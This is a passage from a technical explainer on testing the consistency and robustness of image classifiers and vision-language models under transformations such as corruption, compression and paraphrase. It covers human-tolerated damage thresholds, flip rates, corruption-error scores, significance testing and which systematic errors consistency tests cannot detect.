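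People could evidently still spot a car when most of the visual information was gone, but these thresholds don't apply to other questions or other kinds of image. Frost that leaves a car recognisable may hide its number plate. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny, blurry pictures, the accuracy threshold was 0.61 for frost and 0.60 for JPEG compression. Hu and colleagues therefore say that testers must collect new human data for each combination of task, image type and transformation. The thresholds seem stable within one combination, because random subsets containing 60% of the images gave similar results.

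The thresholds also describe averages. Even within the tolerated range, the car in a particular photo may have become unrecognizable, so a single changed answer doesn't prove a fault. No participant saw two versions of the same image, so the human figures for prediction-preservation compare answers from different people. They measure agreement within a group, which is not quite the same as one person's consistency.

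None of the 13 image classifiers in the study could be shown with 95% confidence to meet the requirements, but this doesn't prove that they all fell short. With Gaussian noise, the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard network, was an estimated 0.45 percentage points too low, with a standard error of 0.61, so it may have met the requirement. Other shortfalls were clearer. Under JPEG compression, one network trained to resist corruption had the second-smallest loss of accuracy of the seven tested. But it kept only 93.7% of its predictions when the requirement was 99.9%, the worst result of the seven.

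The team also compared their ranges with ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, two widely used collections of damaged images with five fixed levels of severity. For some transformations, such as brightness, the collections went beyond what people tolerate, so some of the errors counted against a model were ones people would make too. For others, such as frost on ImageNet photos, the collections stopped short of that limit and missed model errors that people would not make.

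### From a threshold to the full range

A threshold treats all damage below it alike and ignores everything above it. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, replaced it with a curve. They measured how often a model is right, or keeps its answer, at every level of visual change v from 0 (undamaged) to 1 (nothing left), and averaged over all levels:

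R_a = average over v of P(f(x′) is correct)

R_p = average over v of P(f(x′) = f(x))

Visually-continuous corruption robustness is scored as the area under a curve, so the score doesn't depend on how many test images fall at each level of visual change. ImageNet-C's images are spread less evenly across those levels. For the nine corruptions that both projects used, they covered only 33–59% of the range.

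The human data came from 7,718 participants, who sorted images with 14 kinds of corruption into 16 categories. Two scores compare a model's curve with theirs. The human-relative model robustness index is

HMRI = 1 − (average human lead) / (human average)

where the lead counts as zero wherever the model is ahead. The model robustness superiority index is

MRSI = (average model lead) / (model average)

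Suppose people average 0.80 over the whole range of damage levels, and their lead over the model averages 0.20, counted as zero where the model is ahead. HMRI is then 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75. If the model's lead, counted the same way, averages 0.03, the model's own average is 0.80 − 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.63, and MRSI is 0.03/0.63, or about 0.05. Two scores are necessary because a model can be worse than people on lightly damaged images and better on heavily damaged ones.

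None of the 21 models matched human accuracy over the full range, and the gap was largest for blur. Three models were at least as consistent as people at every level of Gaussian noise. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, came closest to people overall. The 21 models were classifiers available by 2024, such as CLIP and DINOv2, so the results don't describe today's vision-language models. Part of the gap came from a lack of training on damaged images. Retraining a ResNet-50 on about 12,000 of them raised its HMRI for accuracy under glass blur from 0.57 to 0.77.

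Human experiments are expensive, but Shen and colleagues found that some results can be reused. People's performance curves were statistically indistinguishable across four kinds of noise, and likewise across five kinds of blur. A tester with human data for one of those kinds of noise can therefore use it for the other three.

Averaging over the full range, however, includes meaningless comparisons near v = 1, where the image no longer supports any answer but R_p still gives a model credit for keeping its original one. The human-tolerated range excludes most of these comparisons, so it is better for deciding whether a changed answer is a fault. The full curve is better for comparing models with people.

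### Testing the data for the symmetry

A tester can also look for evidence in labelled data. *Testing for geometric invariance and equivariance* (Christie and Aston, 2022) presents a hypothesis test for whether the correct answers have an assumed symmetry. The test needs no trained model, so a designer can run it before building a network that assumes the symmetry.

The data are inputs X_i with labels Y_i = f(X_i) + noise. Here f is the true function rather than a model. For yes-or-no labels, f(x) is the probability of "yes". The hypothesis is that f(Tx) = S f(x). If it holds, then S Y_i is a legitimate noisy label for the transformed input TX_i. The test finds the input X_j in the data that lies closest to TX_i and compares the two labels. They may differ a little because the inputs differ, so the tester has to supply a bound V on how much f can vary between two inputs, such as a constant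 times their distance. The quantity of interest is the excess over this bound:

D = |S Y_i − Y_j| − V(TX_i, X_j)

If the symmetry holds, only noise can make D positive. Suppose the difference between two noise terms reaches a threshold t with probability at most p_t. Then each random draw gives D ≥ t with probability at most p_t, so the tester can compare the number of such draws among m with a binomial distribution. With p_t = 0.05 and 100 draws, the tester should expect no more than about five. Twelve or more would have a probability of at most about 0.4%, so the tester would reject the symmetry. Christie and Aston call this the asymmetric variation test. A variant compares transformed pairs with untransformed ones, which takes more computation but doesn't require the tester to know the scale of V or the distribution of the noise.

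In an experiment on handwritten digits, the test correctly rejected mirror symmetry for all seven digits that have a handedness, such as 3, which is no longer a 3 when mirrored. It did not reject rotation for any digit, which was an error for 6, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9. The data for each digit contained only upright and mirrored copies, so a rotated 6 had no close neighbour whose label could contradict the hypothesis that rotation preserves the label.

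Failing to reject a symmetry is therefore weak evidence for it, according to the paper, and noise makes the evidence weaker. In simulations with 1,000 data points and 1,000 draws, the test rejected a false symmetry in all 100 runs when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, but in only 9 of 100 when it was 1. The test also can't be reversed to prove a symmetry, because every symmetric function has non-symmetric functions arbitrarily close to it.

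### Would the test work for lossy transformations?

The abstract of Christie and Aston's paper describes a test for any semigroup, which would include lossy transformations. But the section that derives the test begins by assuming a group, and the paper doesn't discuss the difference. *Estimating Maximal Symmetries of Regression Functions via Subgroup Lattices* (2023) also states the test for groups only.

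Much of the derivation still holds, because the bound on D uses the symmetry equation and the linearity of S but no inverses. However, the bound also requires S to leave the noise distribution unchanged. This is automatic for invariance, where S does nothing, but a lossy answer map usually violates it. For example, if a label has two components and S sets the second to zero, S also erases the noise in that component, so the tester needs a new bound.

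A more serious problem is that the coin-toss calculation treats the draws as independent. Christie and Aston justify this on the grounds that two transformed inputs will rarely share a nearest neighbour in a large dataset. Lossy transformations make sharing common, because they merge inputs. In the extreme case of total occlusion, every TX_i is the same grey image, so all 100 comparisons use the same neighbour and the same label. If that label is unusually noisy, dozens of comparisons can exceed the threshold together, and the test will reject a true symmetry on what looks like strong evidence. Using each neighbour only once would reduce the problem but leave fewer comparisons.

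Like the rotated 6, a heavily compressed photo has no close neighbours in a collection of clean photos, so V is large and the test rarely rejects anything. To give the test a chance of rejecting, the tester has to add compressed photos with their own labels. The test would then be valuable, because for yes-or-no labels the hypothesis f(Tx) = f(x) is the condition for sufficiency. But the labels must come from what actually happened, such as whether the milk had gone off. Labels copied from the original photos to their compressed versions can still reveal lost evidence, provided that the compressed photos are representative and merged photos keep their separate labels. If annotators instead guess the labels from the compressed photos, the test measures the annotators' judgements.

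### Checking rewritten text

Text has no established counterpart to visual change, and test suites often contain too many rewritten questions for people to read, so testers rely on automatic checks. The simplest compare surface features. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash paraphrase school maths problems in 11 languages, and accepted a paraphrase only if it contained exactly the same numbers as the original. This check catches a dropped or altered number but misses a swap, such as "Ann has 5 apples and buys 3 pears" becoming "Ann has 3 apples and buys 5 pears".

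As a further check, the team had Gemini solve both versions. Its answers matched in 87–100% of cases, depending on the language and the set of problems. Gemini had also written the paraphrases, though, so it may have misread a problem the same way twice. Liu and colleagues also altered one number in each problem, which was meant to change the answer. Gemini still gave the original answer in 4–16% of cases, and the team concluded that around 10% of these edits had left the correct answer unchanged.

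Other checks use a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. One direction isn't enough. "The pump failed in March" follows from "The pump failed on 14 March after a leak", although the day and the cause are gone. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) therefore scores a rewrite by the weaker of the two directions:

min(P(x′ follows from x), P(x follows from x′))

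*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combined this two-way check with a language model that judged whether both questions asked for exactly the same information. When people reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs, they agreed in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset. This is good, but the remaining errors matter when a model rarely changes its answers. If 5% of the pairs are invalid and a model changes its answer on 6%, the invalid pairs could account for most of its apparent inconsistency.

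A two-way check is also unsuitable for a lossy transformation because it rejects any loss of information, even when a summary keeps everything needed to answer the question. *AgentDiff* (2026) uses a more suitable criterion. A model judge compares a rewritten question with the original and its reference answer, and accepts the rewrite if correct solutions would give the same answer. However, this requires a reference answer, which consistency tests were supposed to do without. The judge was also small, with about 7 billion parameters.

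Model judges also make mistakes. *SPARTA* (2025), a study of paraphrases designed to mislead vision models, found that judges often accepted long or abstract rewrites that read like riddles. The remedies included stricter instructions, accepting only the top score of 5, and filtering out rewrites whose meaning was too far from the original. Some errors are visible only in context. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives the example of a question asking which two terms describe weather. A paraphrase turned the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" into "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The meaning is the same, but both human annotators objected that these were no longer two terms.

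Human checkers do better with a list of what to look for. The native-speaker validators in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) had instructions to reject a paraphrase that flipped a negation, changed a number or name, reversed a comparison, or swapped a subject and object, but not one that differed only in style. They corrected faulty paraphrases instead of discarding them. Discarding them tends to remove the sentences that are hardest to rephrase, which biases the test suite.

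The weakest form of validation relies on the models under test. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) generated about 265,000 paraphrases. They cited as evidence of the paraphrases' quality that the number of distinct answers from models rose steadily with the number of paraphrases per question. But adding a paraphrase can never reduce the number of distinct answers, so bad paraphrases would produce the same pattern. Average accuracy was also the same, 0.54, on the first and last paraphrase of each question, which suggests that the two sets were equally hard, but not that either preserved the questions' meaning. Lunardi and colleagues acknowledge that manual checks are still needed.

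### When people are the wrong standard

A human standard makes sense for driving, Hu and colleagues' main example, because the system takes over a task that people already do by sight. It is harder to defend where models perceive more than people do. Under Gaussian noise with a visual change above 0.85, the three best models in Shen and colleagues' study recognised objects more accurately than people, so the images still held evidence that people had failed to use. Some participants might have found it with more time, since they had only a fifth of a second per image.

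Human performance can therefore show that the answer survived, but not that it was lost. If people answer as well as before, the evidence they used is still there, so missing information is unlikely to explain why a model now does worse. If people fail, the evidence may be gone, or it may still be there in a form they can't use. A tester can cover more cases by counting success by any person or other model as evidence that the answer survived. That person or model has to do better than it could from the question alone, since models can answer many questions about images without seeing them.

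Models can also be sensitive to differences that don't affect people. People responded similarly to Gaussian and uniform noise, but at high noise levels the models performed better with uniform noise. The difference between the inputs doesn't excuse this on a question such as "Is this a car?", because the correct answer is the same for both and people's responses show that it can be found.

The objection is much stronger when the answer depends on details that people never use. A model might detect an edited photo from faint irregularities in the pixels, which mild JPEG compression could erase. People wouldn't notice the compression, so their decisions would stay the same and the change would fall within the tolerated range. If people can only guess on the originals, their accuracy never falls, and the tolerated range extends to a blank image. The method would then require the model to be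 as accurate on blank images as on intact ones. Before adopting a human-tolerated range, a tester should check that people can answer the question from the undamaged input.

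## Which score measures consistency?

Suppose a tester has checked that the right answers survive a transformation, and then runs a model on 100 items before and after it. The model gets 80 right both times:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is unchanged, but 30 items switched between right and wrong. The model was right on 81% of the copies of items it had got right and 75% of the copies of items it had got wrong, so whether its first answer was right hardly predicts whether its second will be.

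Accuracy therefore can't measure consistency, but the flip rate can if the tester splits it by direction and compares it with how often the model changes its answer when the input stays the same.

### Accuracy drop and flip rate

Let n be the number of items, b the number that go from right to wrong, and c the number that go from wrong to right. Then

accuracy drop = (b − c)/n

correctness flips = (b + c)/n

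The flip rate is the share of items on which the answer changes. It can be higher than the share of correctness flips because a model may replace one wrong answer with another. In the example, the flip rate is between 30% and 35%, depending on how many of the five items that were wrong both times changed to a different wrong answer. If the transformation has an answer map, a flip is any answer that differs from the one the map predicts.

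A flip rate doesn't show whether the changes made the answers worse. Splitting it gives a loss rate (15/80, or 19%, in the example) and a gain rate (15/20, or 75%). The split requires correct labels, which the plain flip rate doesn't. Neither version accounts for cases where the model should change its answer because evidence was lost.

These scores can give different results for real models. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, built a test called Bench-C from 849 multiple-choice questions about images. They damaged each image with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and artificial weather, at five levels of severity, and tested 13 vision-language models on the damaged images. On average, accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points, answers switched between right and wrong on 16.9% of the damaged images, and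 the chosen option changed on 23.8%. About seven in every 100 answers therefore changed from one wrong option to another.

Falcon2 was less consistent than DeepSeek-VL2, even though its accuracy fell less. It changed 26.3% of its answers, compared with 20.2% for DeepSeek-VL2, but lost 4.0 points of accuracy, compared with 8.9.

The accuracy drop also favours weak models, because their accuracy has less room to fall. Qwen2.5-VL had the largest drop of the 13 models, at 11.5 points, but it started from the highest accuracy, 66.7%, and was still the most accurate model on damaged images.

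The Bench-C figures are not estimates of how often models fail in ordinary use. Sui and colleagues started with 4,000 questions and discarded any question on which at least one of three small models kept the same answer as the damage increased. From the rest, they chose questions for variety and sensitivity to damage. This selection makes differences between models easier to see but also raises every flip rate.

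### Mean corruption error and flip probability

Many current scores descend from two collections of altered photos that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced for image classifiers. The main score for ImageNet-C, which has 15 kinds of corruption, is the mean corruption error. If E(c, s) is a model's error rate under corruption c at severity s, and A(c, s) is the error rate of AlexNet, a network from 2012, then

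CE(c) = Σ_s E(c, s) / Σ_s A(c, s)

and the mean corruption error is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet itself scores 100%, and lower is better.

Dividing a model's error rate by a reference model's adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. Without this step, the corruptions on which every model does badly would dominate the average. Suppose a model's error rate is 60% under noise and 20% under changed brightness, while AlexNet's is 90% and 40%. The two ratios are 67% and 50%, so the mean is 58%. The division also gives more weight to corruptions on which the reference model makes fewer errors. In this example, cutting the model's error rate by ten points lowers the noise ratio by 11 points and the brightness ratio by 25.

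AlexNet's error rate measures how hard a corruption was for one old network, not how much information the corruption destroyed. Human performance, which the human-relative index above uses, is a better reference for information loss.

Mean corruption error measures accuracy on damaged images, so a model can improve its score just by becoming more accurate in general. A second version of the score subtracts each model's error on clean images before dividing. By that measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible progress from AlexNet to the much more accurate ResNets.

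The result also depends on which corruptions go into the average. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks (2021)* says that two corruptions overlap when networks' robustness to one is correlated with their robustness to the other. A collection with four similar kinds of noise and one kind of blur gives noise four times the weight of blur, whether or not users encounter noise more often.

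ImageNet-P measures consistency more directly. It consists of short sequences in which a photo changes slightly from frame to frame. For m sequences of n frames each, the flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames that receive different answers:

FP = (1/(m(n − 1))) Σ_i Σ_{j≥2} 1[f(x_{i,j}) ≠ f(x_{i,j−1})]

Here x_{i,j} is frame j of sequence i, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The score doesn't need correct labels. In noise sequences, neighbouring frames are no more alike than distant ones, so the score compares each frame with the first one instead. Confusingly, Hendrycks and Dietterich use "flip rate" only for this probability divided by AlexNet's.

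Suppose a sequence has 31 frames, and a model answers "cat" for the first 15 and "dog" for the other 16. Comparing each frame with the one before it gives one mismatch in 30 comparisons, while comparing each later frame with the first gives 16 in 30. Comparing neighbours therefore detects flickering answers but gives little weight to a lasting change, which matters more to someone who will only submit the damaged version.

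### Scores based on probabilities

The total variation distance between a model's two answer distributions measures how much its probabilities change, even if its answer stays the same. With two possible answers, the distance is the change in the probability of either one, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 gives a distance of 0.4. It doesn't show whether the change was for the better.

Bench-C's Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) tries to include that. It uses the probabilities p₁, …, p_K that a model gives to the K answer options. The gap between confidence and correctness is

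C = |r − max p_k|

where r is 1 if the most probable option is correct and 0 if it isn't. The model's uncertainty is its entropy, scaled to run from 0 for certainty to 1 when all options are equally likely:

S = −Σ p_k log p_k / log K

Let ΔC and ΔS be the changes in C and S from the original image to the damaged one, and let [z]₊ be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊[−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊[−ΔC]₊

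The score is positive if confidence and correctness move closer together, but the reward is smaller if the model also becomes less certain. The score includes an extra penalty if they move apart while the model becomes more certain.

Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.7 and the three others 0.1 each. After the damage, it gives one wrong option 0.85 and the rest 0.05 each. C rises from 0.30 to 0.85 and S falls from 0.68 to 0.42, so RAS is −0.55 − 0.55 × 0.25, or about −0.69. If the damage instead lowers the correct option to 0.4 and raises the others to 0.2 each, RAS is −0.30, although the model's answer hasn't changed.

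All 13 models had negative average scores, from −0.049 to −0.118. Sui and colleagues also report that mild corruption can raise accuracy while making the answer distribution worse. This is possible because answers that went from right to wrong scored −0.71 on average, while answers that went from wrong to right scored only +0.46. The remaining cases scored about −0.02. If 10 items in 100 go from right to wrong and 12 go from wrong to right, accuracy rises by two points, but the average score at these rates is about −0.03. Accuracy gains must be limited to certain conditions, because every model lost accuracy on average across all corruptions and severities.

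Ranking the models by RAS gives a similar order to ranking them by accuracy drop. Eight of the 13 models have the same rank under both scores, and none moves by more than two places. Most of the average loss comes from right answers that became wrong, which the accuracy drop already counts.

RAS can also reward overconfidence. Suppose two models answer every two-option question correctly on the original images, with a confidence of 0.9, and are right on 60% of the damaged ones. On the damaged images, the first model keeps its confidence at 0.9, and the second lowers it to 0.6, as the averaging rule requires. The first model scores 0 when it is right and −0.8 when it is wrong, for an average of −0.32. The second scores −0.3 and −0.5, for a worse average of −0.38, even though its confidence matches its accuracy. Log loss ranks them correctly, at 1.42 bits for the first model and 0.97 for the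 second, where lower is better. A tester who has correct labels and probabilities should therefore report the change in log loss, with RAS as a supplement at most.

Companies often don't disclose their models' probabilities, so the tester has to estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly. In a small trial with Qwen3-VL-Plus, Sui and colleagues got an average RAS of −0.036 this way, compared with −0.037 from the model's actual probabilities. Distances are harder to estimate than averages because random variation inflates them. If a model answers "yes" half the time, the share of "yes" differs by about 0.125 on average between two batches of 20 answers to the same input.

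### A model's disagreement with itself

A model that samples its answers can flip without any transformation. If it answers "yes" with probability 0.8, two runs on the same input disagree with probability

1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32

A tester who compares one run on each original with one run on its copy would record a flip rate of 32% even if the copies were identical to the originals.

The tester therefore needs to run each input several times. Let p_a be the probability of answer a for the original and q_a its probability for the transformed input. An answer to one differs from an answer to the other with probability 1 − Σ p_a q_a. Subtracting the average of the two self-disagreement rates leaves

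(1 − Σ p_a q_a) − ½(1 − Σ p_a²) − ½(1 − Σ q_a²) = ½ Σ (p_a − q_a)²

This excess disagreement is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. (If the transformation should change the answer, the tester applies the answer map to the original's answers first.)

Subtracting only the original's self-disagreement can produce a negative score. If the model above always answers "yes" after the transformation, its answers to the two inputs differ 20% of the time. Subtracting the original's 32% self-disagreement gives −0.12, while the full formula gives 0.04.

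Free-text answers need a measure of similarity, because two long answers are almost never identical. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 42 models on 30 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor involving time, and on four paraphrases of each prompt written by GPT-4.1. Each model answered every version 20 times. A separate model turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity score measured how closely two lists aligned, with 1 for a perfect match. The average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to the original and answers to a paraphrase.

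Going by the first figure, 0.179 of the gap between 0.781 and 1 is there when the wording stays the same, and paraphrasing adds only 0.040. Even that 0.040 may not be entirely due to a shift in what the models wrote, because the paraphrases may have produced more varied answers, and Jiang and colleagues measured self-similarity only for the original wordings.

The scale also exaggerates agreement. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of Jiang and colleagues' models. Pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. The practical range therefore runs from about 0.71 for different ideas to 0.82 for repeated answers to one prompt. The loss of 0.040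 is more than a third of that range, although the comparison is rough because the two analyses used different sets of prompts.

A tester who wants to know whether the content changed should therefore label the content. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model record what each answer compared time to, which let them count ideas directly instead of inferring them from similarity scores.

### The worst case

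An average over transformations can hide one that flips many items. A tester can instead report the highest flip rate of any transformation, or the share of items that flip under at least one. These two numbers can differ widely. If two transformations each flip 10 of 100 items, and no item flips under both, the highest flip rate is 10%, but 20% of items flip under at least one transformation.

The share of vulnerable items can only grow as the tester adds transformations. If each of 15 harmless-looking changes flips an item with an independent probability of 2%, then 26% of items flip at least once. With the 95 combinations of corruption and severity in Bench-C, even a probability of 1% would flip 62% of items at least once. A worst-case figure therefore can't be interpreted without the number of attempts, and two models can be compared only if they faced the same transformations. The worst-case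 figure suits settings where someone can keep trying until a change works. For a user who uploads one compressed photo, the average over realistic compressions is more informative.

Randomness also inflates worst-case scores, because each additional run is another chance for the answer to flip. The fair baseline is the share of items whose answer flips at least once when the tester reruns the unchanged input the same number of times.

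### Testing whether a difference is real

Because the model answers the same items before and after the transformation, the tester should compare the results in pairs. McNemar's test does this for accuracy. It uses only the items whose correctness changed, and checks whether changes from right to wrong are as likely as changes from wrong to right. In the opening example there are 15 of each, so there is no evidence that accuracy changed.

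Now suppose there are 14 losses and two gains, so accuracy falls from 80% to 68%. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven with probability 0.004. A test that treated the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would give about 0.05 and miss how strong the evidence is. The standard error of the accuracy drop is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which is 3.8 percentage points in this case. In the opening example it is 5.5 points, so 100 items with no measured drop are still compatible with a true drop of about ten points.

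McNemar's test doesn't measure consistency, because it only compares the number of losses with the number of gains and finds no difference between 15 losses and 15 gains. To compare the consistency of two models, the tester can apply the same coin-toss calculation to the items on which only one model flips. To test a single model that samples its answers, the tester can pool the answers to each original and its copy, repeatedly split them into two groups at random, and count how often the excess disagreement is at least as large as the value measured between the real groups.

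Altered versions of the same item are not independent. Bench-C has 80,655 damaged images but only 849 questions. If the images were independent, a flip rate of 24% would have a standard error of 0.15 percentage points. If all versions of a question behaved alike, it would be 1.5 points. The true standard error lies between these values, and the tester can estimate it by resampling whole questions. Sui and colleagues report no significance tests, so small gaps in their rankings, such as the one between scores of −0.057 and −0.058, may be due to chance.

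Schaeffer and colleagues used a more cautious unit of analysis, the topic, when they tested whether rewording a prompt makes answers more varied. They had 750 answers to each wording on each of 12 topics, but they compared wordings topic by topic and counted only the direction of each change. If each direction were due to chance, the two-sided probability of all 12 topics changing in the same direction would be 2/2¹², or about 0.0005, the lowest this test can give. Most of the gains in variety reached this limit, both within single models and across the pooled answers.

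### Curves over severity

Testing at a single severity can make a model look better or worse than it is, so the tester should plot the loss rate and the gain rate as separate lines across a range of severities. The horizontal axis should show measured damage, such as the visual change defined earlier, rather than the severity setting. The lines should start with repeated runs on the undamaged image, to show how often the model's answers change when the image doesn't. The tester can compute error bars by resampling whole questions.

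The ends of the lines, where corruption is strongest, need careful interpretation. If the input has no useful information left and the model guesses among four options, it will be right a quarter of the time, so its loss rate approaches 75% and its gain rate 25%. On Bench-C, stronger corruption made RAS worse for questions the models had originally got right, but better for those they had got wrong. Sui and colleagues interpret the improvement as instability rather than genuine correction. A drift towards guessing would explain it, since some wrong answers would become right by luck and the model would lose confidence in the others, which improves RAS.

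Even separate lines don't show whether the same items fail each time. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 items wrong at each of five severities. One may fail on the same 20 items every time, while the other fails on a different 20 each time and so gets every item wrong once. Sui and colleagues therefore also followed each question through all five severities for every model and corruption, which gave 209,703 paths. They call a loss persistent if the model stays wrong after its first error, and transient if it later recovers.

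Persistent losses had worse RAS values, but transient losses can be better evidence of a fault. If a model fails at severity 3 but answers correctly at severity 4, where the image contains less information, the severity 3 image probably still contained enough information to answer. The correct answer could also be a lucky guess, which the tester can check for by running the model several more times at severity 4.

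## Which errors can a consistency test never find?

A model that answers "yes" to every question passes every invariance test, but a quick look at its answers reveals the problem. A model that reads every bar chart 10% too high is harder to notice. It reports 55 for a bar of 50 and 110 for a bar of 100, so taller bars still get higher numbers. Redrawing the chart in other colours or fonts doesn't change its answers, because the misreading doesn't depend on style. The model gets a perfect invariance score even though every number it reports is wrong.

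Training a model to be consistent can make it less accurate. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) drew each set of data in eight styles. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own majority answers for 250 charts, without checking whether those answers were right, and tested it on 100 charts of two other types. In all five runs, agreement between styles rose and the accuracy of the majority answer fell by 10 to 27 percentage points. But Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026) had reported gains on nine benchmarks from a similar method with photos and different models.

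Without such training, agreement was a useful guide. When a right and a wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had higher agreement in 86–91% of cases, depending on the model. Agreement misleads when a model often repeats the same wrong answer. Suppose the most common wrong answer never makes up more than 1/L of all wrong answers to a question. Khanbayov and Kurban show that a majority answer with a share above 1/L must then be right. If the wrong answers split evenly between two values, L is 2 and a share above 50% is enough. A misreading that ignores style always produces the same wrong answer, so L is 1 and even full agreement doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

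### Errors that commute with the answer map

*Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) identifies which errors a given test misses. The paper's tests change a chart's data as well as its style. If a tester doubles every value in a chart, the correct reading of each bar doubles too, so the tester has an answer map (a rule for how the answer should change) without knowing any correct answer.

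Let a be the correct answer for the original chart, and describe the misreading as a function e, so that the model reports e(a). For a perfect reader, e(a) = a. An error is systematic if e stays the same when the tester changes the style or edits the data. The edit changes the correct answer to S(a), and the model reports e(S(a)). Applying the answer map to the model's original answer gives S(e(a)). The residual is the distance between these two results:

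ρ = d(e(S(a)), S(e(a)))

This is the gap in the naturality square, written in terms of the model's error. It is zero exactly when the error e and the answer map S commute at a, meaning that applying them to a in either order gives the same result. A test therefore fails to detect a systematic error exactly when the error commutes with the test's answer map.

A model that always answers k has e(a) = k, so its residual is d(k, S(k)). The test detects this exactly when S changes k. For example, a model that always answers "left" passes every test that dims the photo but fails one that mirrors it.

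### What a whole suite misses

The errors that commute with S form its centralizer, C(S). An error escapes a suite only if it escapes every test in it, so the undetected errors are those that lie in all the centralizers at once:

U = C(S₁) ∩ C(S₂) ∩ … ∩ C(Sₙ)

This set is the joint centralizer. Adding a test can shrink it but never enlarge it.

Adding an invariance test never shrinks the set of systematic errors that go undetected. The test's answer map leaves every answer unchanged, so it commutes with every such error, and its centralizer contains them all. Restyling the chart more times would not expose a model that always reads 10% too high. This result covers only systematic errors, which don't depend on the chart's style. If a model misreads only yellow bars, redrawing the chart in blue can reveal the error.

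Khanbayov and Kurban's formula describes what a suite misses, which is easier than choosing the best suite. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models* that finding the smallest set of metamorphic relations that covers a chosen collection of faults is equivalent to the set cover problem, which has no known efficient exact method. Khanbayov and Kurban present their formula as an alternative to such a search, but it requires the tester to assume a class of possible errors and doesn't pick the smallest suite.

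### Two edits that catch every affine error

An affine error has the form e(a) = αa + β. This covers a constant factor, a constant offset, any combination of the two and, if α = 0, a constant answer. If the tester multiplies the data by c, the reported and expected answers differ by

e(ca) − c·e(a) = β(1 − c)

If the tester adds δ, they differ by

e(a + δ) − (e(a) + δ) = δ(α − 1)

If c ≠ 1 and δ ≠ 0, both differences are zero only if β = 0 and α = 1, which means there is no error. The two edits together therefore catch every affine error, although neither catches them all alone.

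Suppose a bar has the value 50. The tester makes one chart in which it is 100 and another in which it is 110:

| Model's error | Original answer | Doubled: reported / expected | 60 added: reported / expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1a | 55 | 110 / 110 | 121 / 115 |
| a + 7 | 57 | 107 / 114 | 117 / 117 |
| 1.1a + 6 | 61 | 116 / 122 | 127 / 121 |
| always 40 | 40 | 40 / 80 | 40 / 100 |
| always 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 60 |

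A doubling test can't detect an error that multiplies every answer by the same factor, and a test that adds 60 can't detect one that shifts every answer by the same amount. The doubling test also misses a model that always answers 0, because twice 0 is still 0.

As with the summarised and translated pump reports, testing only the combination of two edits can miss errors that testing each edit separately would catch. Suppose the tester doubles a bar of 50 and then adds 60, which makes it 160. A model that reports a value a as 1.1a + 6 gives 61 for the original bar and 182 for the edited one. The expected answer is also 182, because 2 × 61 + 60 = 182. Each edit alone produces a gap of 6, but the gaps are in opposite directions and cancel when the edits are combined. Testing the combination takes fewer runs of the model but never catches additional systematic errors, because if the square for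 each edit holds, so does the square for the combination.

The guarantee holds only if numbers are compared exactly, but Khanbayov and Kurban allow them to differ by 5%. If the tester adds 10 instead of 60, the model that reads 10% too high reports 66 instead of the expected 65. The difference is 1.5%, so the model passes. The tester would have to add more than 55 to detect the error, and no increase would be large enough to detect it in a model that reads 4% too high.

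### Swapping and rotating labels

A consistency test needs different edits when the answer is a label. Suppose a chart shows sales of six products, A to F, and the question is which sold most. A systematic error might permute the labels, for example by always swapping A and B. There are 6! = 720 permutations, including the correct reading.

If the tester swaps the labels A and B on the chart, the model that confuses them passes. When A is correct, the model outputs "B". After the swap, B is correct and the model outputs "A", as the answer map predicts. In general, the test can't detect a permutation that commutes with the swap, that is, one that keeps A and B together as a pair, in either order, and rearranges the other four labels in any way. There are 2 × 4! = 48 such permutations, of which one is the correct reading and 47 are errors.

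A cyclic relabelling moves every label one place, from A to B, B to C and so on, with F becoming A. Only permutations that shift all labels by the same number of places commute with it. There are six of these, the correct reading and five errors. The cycle detects a model that swaps A and B. Such a model reads A as "B", so after the relabelling the expected answer is "C", but the model says "A".

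For m labels, a swap leaves 2(m − 2)! permutations undetected and a cycle leaves m. The cycle leaves fewer undetected when there are five or more labels, the two are equal at four, and the swap leaves fewer at three.

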